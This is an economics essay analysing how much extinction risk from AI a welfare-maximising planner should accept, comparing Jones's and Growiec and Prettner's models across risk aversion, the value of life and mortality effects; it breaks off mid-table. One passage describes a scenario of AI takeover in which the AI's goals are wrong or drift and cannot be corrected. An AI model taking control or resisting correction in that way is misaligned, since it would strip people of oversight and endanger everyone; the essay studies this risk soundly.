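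The model also applies to repeated gambles, which harsimony raises as an open question. Suppose a planner with γ = 2 accepts a 4.9% risk for 10% growth, survives, and is immediately offered a second gamble for a singularity. Welfare is now 341.7 out of a possible 350, so the planner accepts a risk of at most 2.4%. The chance of surviving both gambles is 92.9%, the same as in a single gamble for a singularity at the 7.1% cutoff. However many one-off gambles the planner takes for extra consumption, their combined risk never exceeds 7.1%, provided that the bound stays fixed and death rates don't change. Log utility sets no such limit, and a long enough series of acceptable gambles makes extinction almost certain.

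The objection is stronger against using one number for several purposes. In the ceiling formula, γ determines both how much people value a further rise in consumption and how quickly ordinary growth makes that rise unnecessary. Growiec and Prettner, who use the same kind of utility function, caution that it ties humanity's willingness to risk extinction to an individual's willingness to trade consumption today for consumption later. They call its use for existential risk "uncharted territory", with only a few earlier papers to draw on. Someone who saves readily for retirement, which suggests a low γ, might still refuse a gamble on everyone's survival that a planner with the same γ would accept.

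## How the value placed on being alive changes the answer

Two planners with the same γ can disagree by a factor of thousands about how much extinction risk to accept, because γ doesn't determine how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones infers this value, v, from wages and gets v = 6. Growiec and Prettner derive it from an assumption about subsistence. With γ = 2, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts an extinction risk of about 1 in 87,000. If v were 6, the same planner would accept about 1 in 13.

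### Growiec and Prettner's limits on risk

The planner compares two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows at 1.75% a year, roughly its historical rate. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows at between 5% and 40% a year, but everyone may die at takeover. The discount rate ranges from 0.2% to 5%, and γ is 0.7, 1, 1.5 or 2, values chosen to cover the empirical estimates. The lower values of γ also allow for unusually bold people making the decision.

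The table shows the largest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept at a 3% discount rate.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

With γ = 0.7 and 30% growth, utility grows faster than discounting shrinks it, so welfare with AI is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. If the discount rate is as low as 0.2%, however, welfare is infinite even without AI, so the two futures can't be compared.

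The 2026 revision of the paper adds a 0.003% chance that extinction comes 50 years after the takeover. This makes no visible difference when γ is 1 or 1.5. When γ is 2, it cuts the extinction risk the planner will accept at 30% growth by more than half, and at discount rates of 1% or less the planner refuses AI altogether.

Growiec and Prettner treat γ = 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate as their baseline, so their main result is the 0.28% in the table.

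*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a set of slides from February 2026 (Growiec, 2026), used a baseline of γ = 2 and reported a limit on acceptable risk of one in a hundred thousand. By April the baseline was γ = 1.5, and the limit was more than 200 times higher. Both values of γ are plausible, so a model this sensitive to the choice between them gives little guidance about how much risk to accept.

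The limits in the table should be compared with the chance of doom given an AI takeover, because the planner is deciding whether to let a takeover happen. That chance can be much higher than the overall estimates people usually quote. In Growiec and Prettner's four-step breakdown, doom occurs if transformative AI arrives, it takes over, and its goals are either wrong from the start or start out right but later go wrong and can't be corrected. If the probability at each step is 50%, the overall chance of doom is 19%, but the chance given a takeover is 75%.

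### Where the difference from Jones comes from

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption C in multiples of a subsistence minimum, below which people die. Utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or log C when γ = 1.

This equals zero when C is 1, so living at bare subsistence is exactly as good as being dead. The formula has no separate ū for the modeller to set. When γ is above 1, its upper bound is 1/(γ−1), which depends on γ alone. Dividing utility by u′(C)·C, as before, gives the value of a year of life:

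v(C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1), or log C when γ = 1.

So v depends on how many times the subsistence minimum people consume today. The paper describes this starting value, C₀, only as today's consumption level, but its results reveal the number. With log utility, the risk cutoff at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate is

1 − (log C₀ + 0.0175/0.03) / (log C₀ + 0.30/0.03).

Setting this equal to the reported 45.36% gives log C₀ = 10.76, or C₀ = 47,000. The same C₀ reproduces the results for the other values of γ. The next table shows the value of a year of life that this C₀ implies, and how the cutoffs change if v is 6 and everything else stays the same.

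| γ | Implied v | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

With v held at 6, changing γ from 2 to 1.5 only doubles the cutoff. In Growiec and Prettner's version, the same change also cuts the value of a year of life from 47,000 years of consumption to 430, which accounts for most of the change in the cutoff. Their results look extremely sensitive to risk aversion because γ also sets the value of being alive.

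The arithmetic is easiest to follow at γ = 2. Measured in years of today's consumption, the extra growth from AI is worth 18 years, whatever v is. The future that the planner puts at risk is worth

v/0.03 + 30.

The first term is the value of living forever at today's standard of living, and the second is the value of growing richer at 30% a year. The cutoff is the gain from growth divided by the value of the future at risk. With v = 6, it is 18 out of 230, or 7.8%. With v = 47,000, it is 18 out of nearly 1.6 million. The gain is the same in both cases, so the cutoffs differ only because a higher v makes the future at risk more valuable.

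With log utility, the disagreement is small. Growth is then worth 314 years of today's consumption, and the future at risk is worth 533 years with v = 6 or 692 years with Growiec and Prettner's v = 11.

### Could subsistence be a dollar a year?

The number 47,000 looks like American consumption per person in dollars, although the paper doesn't give a unit. If so, the subsistence minimum is one dollar a year. Growiec and Prettner say that dividing by the minimum makes utility independent of the unit of measurement. That is true only if the minimum is a real quantity, such as the cost of enough food to survive. If it is just one unit of the data's currency, the choice of currency affects the tolerable risk of extinction.

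Suppose the minimum is higher, with utility reaching zero at a fiftieth of American consumption (C₀ = 50), roughly the level in the least developed countries. The value of a year of life is then 3.9 when γ is 1, 12 when it is 1.5 and 49 when it is 2. The corresponding cutoffs for acceptable risk are 68%, 8.8% and 1.1%. At γ = 2, the higher minimum raises the acceptable risk more than 900-fold.

The implied values of life are also hard to reconcile with how people behave. With v = 6, someone would give up about 0.6% of the coming year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing that year of life. With Growiec and Prettner's utility function, they would give up 32% when γ is 1.5 and 98% when γ is 2. If people valued life that highly, driving, smoking and dangerous jobs would be almost unknown.

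One reply is that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, so a planner should value survival more highly than workers value their own safety. Growiec and Prettner make the related point that when individuals die, others can have children and the species continues, but nothing makes up for extinction. This is a good reason to consider a higher v than the one inferred from wages. But it doesn't explain why the adjustment should be a factor of 2 when γ is 1, 70 when γ is 1.5 and nearly 8,000 when γ is 2. Anyone who thinks extinction deserves extra weight can add it explicitly and defend its size.

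Their approach does avoid Jones's problem with the very poor, because everyone above subsistence has positive utility. The two approaches set the same number in different ways, because once γ is fixed, choosing v determines the consumption level at which life stops being worth living, and vice versa. With v = 6, that level is 1/403 of American consumption when γ is 1, 1/16 when it is 1.5 and 1/7 when it is 2.

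A modeler would naturally want both a v near 6 for Americans and positive utility for people 50 times poorer. With CRRA utility, that requires γ to be about 1.2 or less. In Jones's model, a planner with γ = 1.2 and v = 6 would accept a 20% risk of extinction for 10% growth, far more than the 4.9% at γ = 2. But these two requirements are weak evidence for such a low γ, because the inference assumes that one CRRA curve describes people at every income from destitution to great wealth, and probably none does. If so, it seems better to fit the curve at today's American consumption, where there is evidence on the value of life, and to admit that it fails for the very poor.

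### Later extinction, rising danger and spending on safety

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after a delay. In their baseline, the planner would still adopt it if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is the same calculation that gives the 0.28% limit on the risk of immediate extinction, because at a 3% discount rate, welfare more than 196 years from now makes up only 0.28% of the total. With v = 6 and γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction after 63 years. Few people would endorse either choice, which is a reason to question the discount rate more than the value placed on life.

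If the annual extinction risk rises with consumption up to a cap, the baseline planner accepts a cap of at most 0.009% a year. The risk is close to its cap almost from the start, so treating it as constant changes little. Under that approximation, setting v to 6 would raise the limit to about 0.5% a year.

Growiec and Prettner report that the baseline planner would never adopt AI if the risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, without a cap. Strictly, their formula does allow a risk that starts at roughly 0.004% a year and rises slowly.

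They conclude that the world invests far too little in making AI safe, and this conclusion depends much less on v. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The figure is still 80% with v = 6, and it is 88% with v = 6 and γ = 2.

These percentages are more plausible than they sound because they apply to people whose consumption grows by 30% a year. At that rate, consumption recovers from an 87.5% cut in seven years, so the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay. The calculation also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. It therefore estimates what safety would be worth, but not how much safety money can buy.

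### Official values of life, and Jones's cutoffs

No official value of a statistical life comes close to implying that a year of life is worth hundreds of years of consumption. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists the US health department's central value for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The central value is close to the US Department of Transportation's figure. The EPA recommends a central value of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of each study.

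Officials still argue about how to use these numbers. In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had issued two years earlier, partly because it could seem to inflate the benefits of regulation, and went back to its previous method. The EPA has stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that the agency's reasons are unsupported. Neither dispute gives a reason to raise v a hundredfold.

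The first row below repeats Jones's division with the health department's values, using a remaining life expectancy of 40.7 years and consumption of $61,285 a year. The second row uses the department's own values for a year of life, which discount later years at 3% and so give each earlier year a larger share of the total value.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, later years not discounted | 2.6 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
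| v, later years discounted at 3% | 4.7 | 10 | 15 |

Jones doesn't discount when he calculates v, although his planner discounts the future everywhere else in the model. That inconsistency makes his planner somewhat too willing to gamble. If v were 10, the cutoff at γ = 2 and 10% growth would be 3.1% instead of 4.9%.

Values of v from 3 to 12, or half to double Jones's 6, cover most of the official range. The table shows his one-off gamble with v at 3, 6 and 12, under his assumptions of 2% growth without AI and an effective discount rate of 2%.

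| γ | 10% growth, v = 3 | 10% growth, v = 6 | 10% growth, v = 12 | Singularity, v = 3 | Singularity, v = 6 | Singularity, v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 24% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 10% | 5.7% | 27% | 17% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Doubling v lowers the cutoff by a little less than half, because extinction also destroys future growth, whose value doesn't depend on v. The shortfall is largest with log utility, where growth makes up much of the future's value. In Jones's first model, which has no ordinary growth, doubling v exactly halves the starting threshold, because that threshold is g/v. If g is 10%, the threshold is 3.3% a year when v is 3, 1.7% when v is 6, and 0.8% when v is 12.

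These differences could change a decision. A planner with γ = 2 who was offered 10% growth in return for a one-off 5% risk would accept if v were 3, narrowly refuse if it were 6 and clearly refuse if it were 12. The choice of γ matters more, though. Raising v from 3 to 12 at γ = 2 lowers the cutoff from 8.7% to 2.6%, a factor of 3.3, while raising γ from 1.5 to 3 at v = 6 lowers it from 10% to 1.9%, a factor of more than 5.

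## Evidence on how fast the value of extra consumption falls

The case for caution depends heavily on people's γ. Economists can't observe γ directly, so they infer it from how much people work, save, insure themselves and pay for safety. Their estimates range from well below 1 to 7 or more.

### Working hours

If the hourly wage of someone who lives on wages alone rises by 1%, an hour of work buys 1% more, which encourages longer hours. But the worker is also 1% richer, so each extra purchase is worth γ% less to them, which encourages shorter hours. The two effects cancel when γ is 1. If γ were 3, people would cut their hours substantially whenever wages rose.

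In *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty (2006) applied this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates of how working hours respond to wages and other income. The average implied γ was 0.71, the highest was 1.78, and only three were above 1.25. People with a high γ might keep working if spending money made work more bearable, so Chetty checked how far spending drops when people lose their jobs. It drops by less than 10%, and even assuming a 15% drop raises the average γ only to 0.97. For γ to be much above 2, higher wages would have to reduce hours more sharply than in any of the 33 sets of estimates.

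### Saving, investing and insurance

Evidence from saving behaviour gives a higher estimate of γ. When interest rates rise, people gain by consuming less now and more later, but those who dislike uneven consumption respond little. In the standard model, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate raises consumption growth by 1/γ of a point. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) cites an earlier meta-analysis by Havranek that puts the response at about a third of a point, which would make γ about 3. Economists disagree about what this number measures. Robert Hall interpreted it in 1988 as people's willingness to shift consumption over time, while Narayana Kocherlakota argued in 1990 that it is more informative about their attitude to risk.

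The final version of the same study, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), avoids this dispute by using only research that estimates the two attitudes separately. It covers 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of consumption and asset returns. Journals and researchers tend to favour large, statistically significant estimates, which inflates the average about sevenfold. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues get an average γ of 1 for studies in economics journals and 2 to 7 for those in finance journals. The most common estimate is 1, but modellers most often assume a value of 10.

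Insurance choices and surveys about hypothetical gambles also tend to imply a high γ. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) reports that across all kinds of studies, the lowest estimates are around 1 and many are above 5. But large values inferred from small gambles imply absurd choices about large gambles, a problem that the economist Matthew Rabin identified. Turning down a coin toss that would permanently either raise consumption by 1.1% or cut it by 1% requires a γ of about 9. A person with that γ would also turn down a coin toss between unlimited consumption and a permanent 9% cut. Hardly anyone would do that, so something other than the falling value of consumption, such as a particular dislike of losses, probably explains much of people's caution about small risks.

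### What the price of safety implies about γ

What people pay for safety is more relevant, because Jones's planner also has to weigh consumption against survival. In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c), which is v times consumption. When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v % and u′(c) falls by γ %, so the dollar value of a year of life rises by

γ + 1/v per cent.

This is the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, if people's consumption rises in line with their income. With v at 6, it should be about 1.2 when γ is 1, 1.7 when γ is 1.5 and 2.2 when γ is 2. Doubling consumption should then multiply the dollar value of a year of life by 2.2 when γ is 1, and by 4.3 when γ is 2.

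Comparisons between people or countries at about the same time mostly give elasticities of 1 or less. In surveys, richer people offer more for a given reduction in risk, but the elasticity is often below 0.5. Meta-analyses of wage studies, including several by Viscusi and his co-authors, generally give 0.5 to 1. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) pooled surveys from many countries and found an elasticity of about 1 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones.

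Comparisons over time give higher figures. Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, used US census wages and industry death rates to estimate the extra pay men received for dangerous work in each decade, and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7. In Taiwan, Hammitt and colleagues estimated that the value of a statistical life rose fivefold between 1982 and 1997, while household earnings rose by 60%.

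The table converts these results into values of γ by subtracting 1/6. It also includes a pair of surveys in Chengdu, China, and a comparison between Mexico and the United States from Hammitt and Robinson's *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (2011).

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys, richer and poorer respondents | mostly 0.1–0.6 | below 0.5 |
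| Meta-analyses of wage studies | 0.5–1.0 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Surveys in richer countries | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Mexico and the United States | 1.4–2.0 | 1.2–1.8 |
| US wages, 1940–1980 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Chengdu surveys, 2005 and 2016 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Taiwanese wages, 1982–1997 | 2–5 | 1.8–4.8 |
| Taiwanese wages, allowing for job choice | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |

The conversion assumes that v is 6 everywhere. If v is lower in poorer places, as Jones's curves imply, the values of γ for Mexico, China and Taiwan should be somewhat lower too.

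An elasticity below 1 would lower γ and also reverse Jones's result that richer societies should accept less risk, because the value of a year of life would rise more slowly than consumption. With an elasticity of 0.55, doubling consumption would reduce v from 6 to 4.4. In the model where the planner chooses how long to run the AI, this would raise the highest annual risk at which the planner would start it from 1.7% to 2.3%.

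### Why estimates over time are higher

Attributing the whole rise in the value of life to income exaggerates the effect of income, because other changes over those decades also raised that value. Costa and Kahn point out that people lose more by dying early if they can expect a long and healthy retirement, and the chance that an American aged 65 would die within a year fell from 3% in 1940 to 2% in 1980. They nevertheless regard their estimate of the trend as a lower bound, partly because workers' compensation became more generous, which reduced the extra pay that employers had to offer for dangerous jobs.

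Workers' choice of jobs creates another problem. The value of life inferred for a worker depends on the job they have taken, and both the available jobs and workers' choices changed as Taiwan grew richer. To deal with this, Hammitt and colleagues estimated a value for each worker in each year, then measured how those values varied with household income and other characteristics. The income elasticity fell from between 2 and 5 to between 0.65 and 0.91. They think Costa and Kahn's estimate has the same problem. However, the method Hammitt and colleagues used relies partly on income differences between workers, so it isn't a fully independent check on the other comparisons between people.

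Those comparisons probably make the elasticity look too low. A survey usually records one year's income, while people's spending depends more on what they expect to earn over many years. Richer people also save a larger share of their income, so a 1% difference in income means a difference of less than 1% in consumption. If consumption rose by only 0.8% for every 1% rise in income, an elasticity of 1 with respect to income would be 1.25 with respect to consumption, and the implied γ would rise from 0.8 to 1.1. The lowest survey results can't be measuring γ, because an elasticity of 0.1 would make γ negative, which would mean that an extra dollar is worth more to the rich than to the poor.

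On balance, this evidence favours a γ near 1 over one near 2. A γ near 2 requires taking the raw trends in Taiwan or Chengdu at face value. Americans' rising spending on health, however, gives some independent support for a γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner call unbounded utility a "counterfactual" case, which seems too strong when so many estimates are at or below 1.

### Acceptable risk without γ

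It is possible to go from the value of life to the acceptable risk without using γ at all. Each 1% rise in consumption raises utility by 1/v %, so anyone who knew v at every level of consumption could add up these increases. For a rise in consumption from 1 to C, the highest acceptable one-off extinction risk would be

δ* = 1 − u(1)/u(C) = 1 − exp(−∫₁^C dc / (c·v(c))).

This is the simplest version of the gamble, in which consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. If v is 6 today and the elasticity of the value of life is the same at every level of consumption, the formula gives these cutoffs.

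| Elasticity of the value of life | Tenfold consumption | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.0 | 32% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.6 | 19% | 24% |
| 2.0 | 14% | 15% |
| 3.0 | 7.9% | 8.0% |

Utility has an upper bound only if the elasticity stays above 1. Published estimates fall both above and below 1, so they don't establish that utility is bounded. They are more informative about how much extinction risk is acceptable for a tenfold rise in consumption, but the answer still ranges from 8% to 49%. It is at least 17% for any elasticity up to 1.7, the top of Costa and Kahn's range.

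### One number for several attitudes

In Jones's model, a single parameter, γ, describes how much people dislike gambling with their consumption, how willing they are to shift it between years, and how much of it they would give up for a longer life. It also determines how the planner weighs the rich against the poor. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who consumes a tenth of the average as to the average person, and with γ = 3 it is worth 1,000 times as much. How much weight to give the poor is a moral judgement that economists can't infer from wages or interest rates. This weighting doesn't affect Jones's one-off gamble, where everyone consumes the same amount, but it would matter if the gains from AI went mostly to people who were already rich.

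The evidence suggests that no single value of γ fits all of these attitudes. People's responses to interest rates imply a γ of about 3. Their attitude to risk implies either 1 or a range of 2 to 7, depending on the type of journal that published the estimates, and the price of safety mostly implies a value closer to 1. Elminejad and colleagues warn that their average of 1 for economics journals does not justify using log utility (γ = 1), because log utility would also require consumption growth to respond to interest rates about three times as strongly as it does.

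Epstein–Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, are the best-known way to separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time. They first convert a lifetime of varying consumption into the constant level that would be equally good, called W. One coefficient determines how much uneven consumption reduces W, and a second coefficient, a, determines how much people dislike gambles over W.

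To apply this to extinction, set W at zero for the dead, and suppose that everyone dies with probability δ. If a is below 1, the gamble is as good as a certain

(1 − δ)^(1/(1−a)) · W.

Avoiding a small risk of death is then worth a share of lifetime consumption equal to 1/(1−a) times the probability of death. To match v = 6, a must be 5/6. The planner would accept a 32% risk of extinction for an immediate and permanent tenfold rise in consumption, and any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption. The coefficient for shifting consumption over time does not affect either result, because consumption is constant after the jump. It matters only when the gains arrive gradually, since people who dislike uneven consumption over time give less weight to later gains.

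So the low response to interest rates doesn't imply that utility from consumption is bounded. In this version of the model, the value of life rises in proportion to consumption (the elasticity of 1 in the previous table). Bounding utility would require a further assumption that makes the value of life rise faster than consumption.

The finance estimates of 2 to 7 can't be used here, because if a is 1 or more, any chance of death makes a gamble worthless. People would then give up everything they own to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Attitudes to gambles over wealth therefore can't simply be applied to gambles over survival, and the value of life needs its own parameter, such as Jones's ū.

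### Consumption levels that nobody has observed

Even a perfect estimate of γ at today's incomes wouldn't show where utility's upper bound lies, or whether it has one. Suppose γ is 2 up to twice the average American's consumption, and 1 beyond that. Utility would pass 7 when consumption reached 5.4 times today's average, and would keep rising without limit. But anyone who studied only people below twice the average would conclude that utility can never exceed 7. For a hundredfold rise in consumption, the planner would accept a 29% risk of extinction, compared with 14% if γ stayed at 2.

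There is little evidence even about people who are well off today. Wage studies depend on workers in dangerous jobs, who are seldom rich. Among college-educated men, Costa and Kahn found no statistically significant extra pay for danger in any of the decades they studied. They had expected this because few of these men did dangerous work.

The limited evidence suggests that γ may fall as incomes rise. Hammitt and Robinson report a study by Kniesner and colleagues of American workers, in which the elasticity of the value of life falls from 2.24 near the bottom of the wage distribution to 1.23 near the top. Subtracting 1/6 gives a γ of about 2.1 for the lower-paid workers and 1.1 for the higher-paid. A lower v among the poor explains little of this difference. With γ fixed at 1.1, the elasticity would reach 2.24 only at about a fiftieth of average US consumption, but the lower-paid workers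 in the study earned around $20,000 a year. If γ kept falling at higher incomes, utility might have no upper bound, but one wage study is far too little evidence to show that.

### Whether new products keep consumption valuable

Trammell's argument that new products raise the limit on utility gives a reason why extra consumption might stay valuable at much higher incomes. In Trammell's model, a person with total consumption C spreads it evenly over n equally priced products. When γ is above 1, utility is

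n · [1 − (C/n)^(1−γ)] / (γ−1),

which can never exceed n/(γ−1). Take γ = 2, ten units of consumption and one product, which gives a utility of 0.9. Doubling consumption raises it only to 0.95. Doubling the number of products instead raises it to 1.6, even though the person now consumes half as much of each.

In most growth models with new products, enough of the old products can make up for the lack of new ones. Trammell's key assumption is that, for at least some new products, they can't, because no quantity of horses can do what a medicine does. Romer (1993), in *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, had already asked why economists paid so little attention to new goods. He blamed the difficult mathematics, but also a deep reluctance to accept that, if genuinely new things can happen at any time, the present world is largely the product of chance.

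People shift their spending towards new products as they get richer. Greenwood and Uysal use this to explain why agriculture's share of US output fell from 46% in 1800 to 1.4% in 2000. The shift shows that people want new products, but not whether a large enough quantity of old ones would have satisfied them equally well.

One objection is that someone with a vast number of horses might be as happy as a middle-class person today, because they would enjoy being richer than everyone else. Trammell replies that the comparison should exclude this effect of status. If everyone in the old society had a million horses, nobody would gain status from them, and he thinks its middle class would still be worse off than today's.

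Others respond that statisticians have overestimated inflation, and that measured consumption would rise much faster if they accounted properly for new products. The usual correction is to estimate how much extra income would compensate someone for not being able to buy a new product. Trammell answers that sometimes no amount would be enough, so no inflation rate can express the difference.

He also argues that new products could explain a puzzle in finance. People demand high returns for holding risky shares, which suggests a high γ, but they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests a low one. According to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), saving makes sense despite a high γ if the money will buy things that don't exist yet. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year, interest rates are 3% and consumption grows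 by 2% a year. The standard formula gives a γ of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. But if the range of products grows by 1% a year, consumption per product grows by only 1%, so γ is 2 and the limit on utility doubles about every 70 years.

This support is weaker than it looks because, as Trammell acknowledges, habits and the wish to keep up with other people could produce the same pattern. Under those explanations, people would go on wanting more money without necessarily being any better off. It is also unclear whether people dislike risk more than uneven consumption. In the economics journals, the corrected average for risk aversion is 1, while the response to interest rates implies a figure of 3 for the dislike of uneven consumption. Chetty's results also fit poorly with Trammell's account. Many of them come from changes in wages or income over a few years, when the range of products hardly changed, yet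 they still imply a low γ.

Estimates of the value of life offer another test of Trammell's model, in which new products keep money useful as people get richer. If the model is right, what people will pay for safety should rise less steeply with income over time than between poorer and richer people in the same year. With γ = 2, v = 6 and the growth rates above, the elasticity would be 1.6 over time and 2.2 between people. The published estimates show the opposite, with higher elasticities over time. The biases in both kinds of estimate could be hiding the effect, but for now this evidence doesn't support the theory.

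Even if the theory is right, new products weaken the case for caution only if AI makes them arrive faster, because they also make the future without AI more valuable. Suppose that γ is 2, the effective discount rate is 2%, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and the range of products grows by 1% a year with or without AI. The planner would then accept a 7.1% risk of extinction for a singularity, the same as if there were no new products. But even a small acceleration has a large effect. If AI raised the growth of the product range to 1.25% a year, the planner would accept a 30% risk.

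## What changes when AI also lowers death rates

The calculations so far assume that people who survive the one-off gamble become richer but don't live any longer. An AI that sped up research enough to produce 10% growth would probably improve medicine too, and Jones suggests it might cure cancer and heart disease. He therefore repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves the mortality rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the planner now accepts a 29% risk of extinction instead of 4.9%. Jones told SIEPR that the size of the increase was a surprise.

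### Cutoffs when mortality halves

Mortality enters the welfare formula only through the effective discount rate d, which is ρ − b + m. Halving m lowers d from 2% to 1.5%, because more people are alive to enjoy each future year. With γ = 2, staying at the upper bound of 7 forever is now worth 7/0.015 = 467 per person alive today, up from 350. The shortfall under 10% growth is 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 9, which leaves 458. Welfare without AI is still 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458 = 29%. A singularity removes the shortfall and raises the cutoff only slightly, to 1 − 325/467 = 30%.

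Most of this comes from the lower mortality. If AI halved mortality but growth stayed at 2%, the shortfall would be 1/(0.015 + 0.02) = 29, welfare would be 438, and the cutoff would be 26%. A planner who already had the lower mortality would accept only a further 4.3% risk for 10% growth.

The table adds a row for γ = 1.5 and a column for lower mortality alone to Jones's own results.

| γ | 10% growth only | Halved mortality only | Both | Halved mortality and a singularity |
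|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 26% | 34% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 27% |

Unlike the cutoff for growth alone, the cutoff for lower mortality alone hardly changes with γ.

### Lives against lives

The reason is easiest to see if consumption never changes. A person's yearly utility is then some constant u, and welfare is u/d both with and without AI. The u cancels:

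δ* = 1 − d(with AI)/d(without AI) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

Dividing the fall in mortality, 0.5 percentage points, by the original discount rate of 2% also gives 25%. Neither γ nor the value of a year of life, v, appears in this formula. The table's cutoffs for lower mortality are slightly above 25% because lower mortality mostly adds later years, which ordinary growth makes a little better than earlier ones. With γ = 2, raising v from 3 to 12 lowers the cutoff for mortality alone only from 26.5% to 25.4%, but it lowers the cutoff for 10% growth alone by more than two-thirds.

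Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". No matter how rich people already are, an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, which is what extinction takes away. The lecture summary from Markus' Academy (2023) describes the choice as "lives vs lives" rather than "lives vs consumption".

The point is even simpler when the extinction risk δ recurs every year, because a person's chance of surviving T years is then e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks. In his 2025 slides, Jones remarks that each person dies either from cancer or from AI. In his first model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI. If mortality is half a percentage point lower while the AI runs, the highest annual extinction risk at which the planner would start it today rises by the same amount, from 1.7% to 2.2%. If the annual extinction risk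 were below 0.5%, the planner would never switch the AI off, because the AI would prevent more deaths than it was expected to cause.

In the one-off gamble, however, the danger comes immediately and the benefit comes much later. Suppose someone accepts a 25% chance of immediate death in return for halving their mortality rate. Their chance of being alive in 20 years drops from 82% to 68%. The two chances become equal after 58 years, at about 56%. After a century, the chance is 45% with the gamble and 37% without it. Whether the gamble is worth taking therefore depends on how much those distant years count, so the discount rate now matters more than γ.

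A modest fall in mortality can be worth as much as unlimited wealth. With γ = 2, a singularity, in which consumption becomes unlimited, raises welfare from 325 to 350. A fall in mortality from 1% to 0.86% produces the same gain without any extra growth, and lengthens the average life in the model from 100 years to 116. The equivalent increase in average life is five years with γ = 3 and about 46 years with γ = 1.5. With log utility, no fall in mortality is worth as much as a singularity, because unlimited consumption then has infinite value.

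### When the future counts for more

In the last two columns of the next table, Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. This reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% if mortality stays at 1%, and to 0.05% if AI halves mortality. All the cutoffs in the table are for a singularity.

| γ | Baseline, mortality unchanged | Baseline, mortality halved | Less discounting, mortality unchanged | Less discounting, mortality halved |
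|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

A planner who gives the future more weight is still more cautious if AI raises only consumption, but accepts an extinction risk of more than 90% if AI also cuts mortality. The short formula gives almost the same result, since 0.5/0.55 is 91%. As the discount rate with AI approaches zero, welfare with AI grows without limit, while welfare without AI stays finite because mortality is higher.

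Jones concludes that people who care about the distant future should value longer lives more, because so many future generations would benefit from them. But this result comes mainly from a much larger population. At a discount rate of 0.05%, half of the welfare in the AI future comes more than 1,386 years from now. By then, the population would be about 1,000 times as large as it would be without AI.

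### Longer lives or more people?

The extra people come from the model's assumption that every living person has children at the same constant rate, b, however long they live. If b is 1% a year, the average person has one child in a life of 100 years and two in a life of 200. The model doesn't distinguish between mothers and fathers, so one child per person keeps the population constant. Once AI halves mortality, the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. It would be 65% larger after a century and 12 times as large after 500 years.

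Jones's planner takes the total view, which counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live. On this view, the extra people are a benefit of AI, and the cutoff depends on how births respond. The next table compares three birth responses, with γ = 2 and a population that would be constant without AI.

| Births after mortality halves | Population | 10% growth | Singularity | Singularity, less discounting |
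|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate per person | grows 0.5% a year | 29% | 30% | 91% |
| Same number each year | gradually doubles | 21% | 23% | 34% |
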